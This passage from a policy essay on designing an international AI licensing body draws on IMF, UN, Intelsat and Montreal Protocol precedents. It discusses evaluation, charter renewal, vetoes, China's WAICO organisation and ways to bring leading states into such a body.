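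*The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) found that the Fund had changed a lending rule in 2010 so that it could lend to Greece, without giving the board a proper chance to discuss the change. Staff had handled some sensitive matters outside the usual channels, and the evaluators could not always establish who had made a decision. The report also acknowledged a perception that the Fund had treated Europe more favourably than other regions.

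That report came out six years after the loan. The office is not supposed to interfere with current lending, which spares the Fund's staff a second set of managers but limits the office to studying past decisions. An AI evaluation office should be able to re-examine a licence within weeks and ask the board to reconsider it. If favouritism affected two of the year's 20 decisions, a random sample of five would miss both 55% of the time. The AI office should therefore start with the decisions that mattered most to a leading state, and add a few others so that no applicant can count on being left out.

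The people most likely to capture the evaluation office are those it evaluates. The IMF's board chooses the director of the IMF's evaluation office and approves its budget. An AI body could fix its evaluation office's budget in its charter, perhaps at 2% of the body's total spending, and bar evaluators from returning to the body's staff.

### Renewing the charter and hearing outsiders

Periodic renewal would give members a regular chance to correct bad terms in the founding agreement. A clause that merely allows a review does little. The UN Charter required members to consider a review conference in 1955. They agreed in principle to hold one at an appropriate time, but never have. In *Reviewing the UN Charter*, Ryan (2026) was still urging governments to begin the diplomatic groundwork. All five permanent members of the Security Council would also have to ratify any amendment, so each can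 protect its own veto.

Commodity treaties put more pressure on their members because they normally expire. Governments have negotiated a series of cocoa agreements since the 1970s, and a UN conference in Geneva adopted the latest in February 2026, according to UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement 2026* (2026). Expiry also carries a risk, as the coffee agreement shows. In 1989 its members, including the United States as the largest importer, could not agree on terms for a new one. They suspended the export quotas that July, and the price of coffee roughly halved within months.

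If an AI body's whole charter expired, developers who wanted no regulation would gain if renewal talks failed, and a leading state could demand concessions in return for its signature. A safer design would keep the licensing duties in force indefinitely and put an expiry date on all the founders' privileges, not just their designated seats. The founders might use aid or chips to get these privileges renewed, but they would have to do so in public and on a known date.

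Excluded states and the public could also have standing, meaning the right to bring a complaint. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI found in 2024 that 118 of the 193 UN members belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Standing would give such countries a formal way to object, though not a seat. The World Bank has allowed something similar since 1993. Two or more people who say that a Bank project has harmed them can ask its Inspection Panel to look into it. The panel's first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. However, the panel needs the approval of the Bank's board to open a full investigation, so the governments that approved a project can also block an investigation of it.

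Competitors could exploit this safeguard by paying others to file complaints. If every complaint delayed a release by a month, a rival might find a €1 million donation to a friendly campaign group well worth the money. Complainants should therefore have to name their funders, and a complaint should suspend a licence only if the tribunal finds an urgent danger.

### The states that can refuse to join

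Governments have considered a strict licensing body for a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear work and license the rest. States that broke the rules would not have been able to veto their punishment. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The talks failed, and the IAEA, founded 11 years later, got no comparable power to license national programmes. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb and might have refused any plan, so the dispute over the veto may not have caused the failure.

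By Pilz and colleagues' estimates, a licensing body would cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they identified if the United States stayed out, and about a tenth if China stayed out too.

Suppose a strict body stops 90% of the dangerous models developed in its member states, but those states host only 10% of frontier development. It would then stop 9% of the world's dangerous models. A body that has made concessions to the leading states might stop only 40% of its members' dangerous models but cover 90% of development, so it would stop 36% of the total. On these figures, the concessions are worth making unless they reduce the share of members' dangerous models that the body stops to below 10%.

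This is a serious argument for compromise, but it overstates the benefits of a weaker body. The models that body failed to stop would probably come from the states that had won the concessions, and those models might well be the most capable. Other governments might also relax their own checks because an international licence seemed to make them unnecessary. And concessions are hard to take back, as the IMF's members have found.

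The American government has so far rejected international oversight of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents that rejection as part of pursuing "real AI sovereignty". During the UN's meetings in September, President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were then on their way to the Security Council to ask for such oversight. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described the heads of the major AI companies as pleading for controls on the technology they were building.

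A different president might side with the companies, but would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Several presidents have supported joining the Law of the Sea convention, but the Senate has never approved it.

Andy Burnham's plan to broker an agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 has a clear advantage in that the United States and China are both members. But the G20 works by consensus and has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Burnham could get a political promise there but would need another forum to turn it into law. Even expecting a promise may be optimistic. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, wrote in an essay last summer that Britain should expect less from Washington, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*.

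The UN's members are divided as well. In November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The count comes from *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade site, and deserves some caution because the article garbles other UN figures. If it is right, supporters cast 58% of the votes for or against but made up only 41% of the UN's members. A licensing body that required a two-thirds majority would have rejected the draft. The vote is a poor measure of how many states would join a licensing body, since some of the 57 may have objected to Russia or to the draft's wording rather than to international oversight.

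### The organisation in Shanghai

China has gone ahead with its own organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), but the organisation operates outside the UN system. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month.

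The full list of countries in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but no leading state apart from China. WAICO cannot license anything. Its tasks include training, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and coordinating technical standards. The standards could eventually matter for licensing, because a body that has agreed how to test models has much of what it needs to decide which ones pass.

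Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. A Council of all members decides by consensus. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With the 29 original signatories, 20 would have to attend, and 14 could carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) With all 37, 25 would have to attend, and 17 could carry a decision if only those 25 voted. Magliveras describes no weighted votes and no veto, so on paper China could lose a vote 36 to one.

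However, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and one of them could decide alone if the other abstained. The Council also adopts the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and approves new members. The first members could therefore decide much of how the organisation works before most signatories join. Büthe and Mattli describe a similar advantage in standards committees.

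WAICO members will pay annual dues based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, adjusted if necessary for their level of development. In the Postal Union, the top class pays 50 times as much as the lowest ordinary one. If China took the top class and the other 36 signatories averaged three units each, China would pay about 32% of the dues. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. A licensing body should not copy that clause, because it could let a Chinese developer pay for work on standards that its own models would have to meet.

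The organisation's seat is in Shanghai. Austria, which hosts the IAEA, holds a large number of posts there, which suggests that China will hold many posts at the new organisation. Magliveras reports no rules on recruiting staff or on whether governments may lend them, and SESEC notes that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

WAICO therefore looks rather like the equal-vote body in the example, with one member well placed to supply its money, staff and technical knowledge. Magliveras calls it "a project devised and so far executed by one state". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that China's attempts to lead on governance would lack traction without its impressive AI models. None of this shows capture, because the organisation has no record of decisions to judge. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European research institute, says outsiders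 know little about WAICO's funding or how it will work, and thinks it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a body that sets norms.

An AI licensing treaty should require more than three ratifications, but it could easily require too many. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions, and it was in force within a year. If an AI treaty required members with half of the world's computing power, the United States could keep it from taking effect by staying out. A 20% threshold would require either the United States or China to join, but not both.

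### What might bring the leading states in

Members could make access to their markets depend on joining. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and eventually every country in the UN joined. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade measures were central to the treaty's success. But the largest producers, including the United States, were members from the start, and the measures mostly threatened smaller countries.

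Suppose complying with the licensing body's rules would cost a developer €3 billion a year in delays and abandoned products. If the developer earns €2 billion a year in profit from the members' markets, it will leave those markets. If it earns €5 billion, it will probably apply for a licence, whatever its government thinks of the treaty. The first few members therefore have little power over the developer, but each new member adds to the pressure. Governments are harder to influence than companies, because a state that sees AI as a source of military strength may accept a large commercial loss to stay free of the body's rules.

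Leading states can also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. Members would need to promise to share the cost if one of them became a target, but such promises tend to weaken once members have to pay.

Control over chip production gives a few smaller countries more power than their markets do. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips. But ASML depends on American parts, which gives the US government a say over its exports. Taiwan could hardly sign a UN treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. A threat to cut off chips would also be more believable against a country trying to develop frontier AI for the first time than against the United States.

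The body could also give the leading states extra influence that shrinks on a schedule. The satellite organisation Intelsat did something close to this. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the votes and managed the system. The founding agreement was expressly temporary, and permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes and phased out Comsat's management role. The United States stayed in, probably because a worldwide network was worth more to it with other countries connected. But a licensing body has less to offer a state that already has the best models.

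The schedule would also have to reduce A's power to block decisions, not just its share of the votes. If A starts with 40% of the votes and loses three percentage points a year, it still has 16% after eight years, enough to block any decision that needs 85%. It loses its veto only in the ninth year, when its share falls to 13%. Until then, the reform would look like steady progress even though A could still block decisions, and A could threaten to leave just before the cut that would end its veto. It would be more honest to set an end date for the veto itself and require several years' notice to withdraw.

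The most promising concession is to give a leading state a veto over changes to the charter but not over individual licences. This would protect the state from what it probably fears most, a regulator that gradually gives itself new powers, without letting it shield its own companies from licensing decisions. The IMF already works roughly this way, though its record also gives reason for caution. The concession would be much safer if the body had permanent staff and the veto ended on a set date.

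Drafters would then have to decide what to put in the charter. If it set the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, A could veto lowering that threshold when better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous. But if a simple majority could change the threshold at any time, the veto would give A little security.

Under the 1974 shipping safety convention, most changes to the technical rules take effect automatically unless objections come from more than a third of the member states or from states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI body could use this compromise to update its thresholds and tests, but it should count only the number of objecting states. If it weighted objections by computing power, the United States could block every change by itself.
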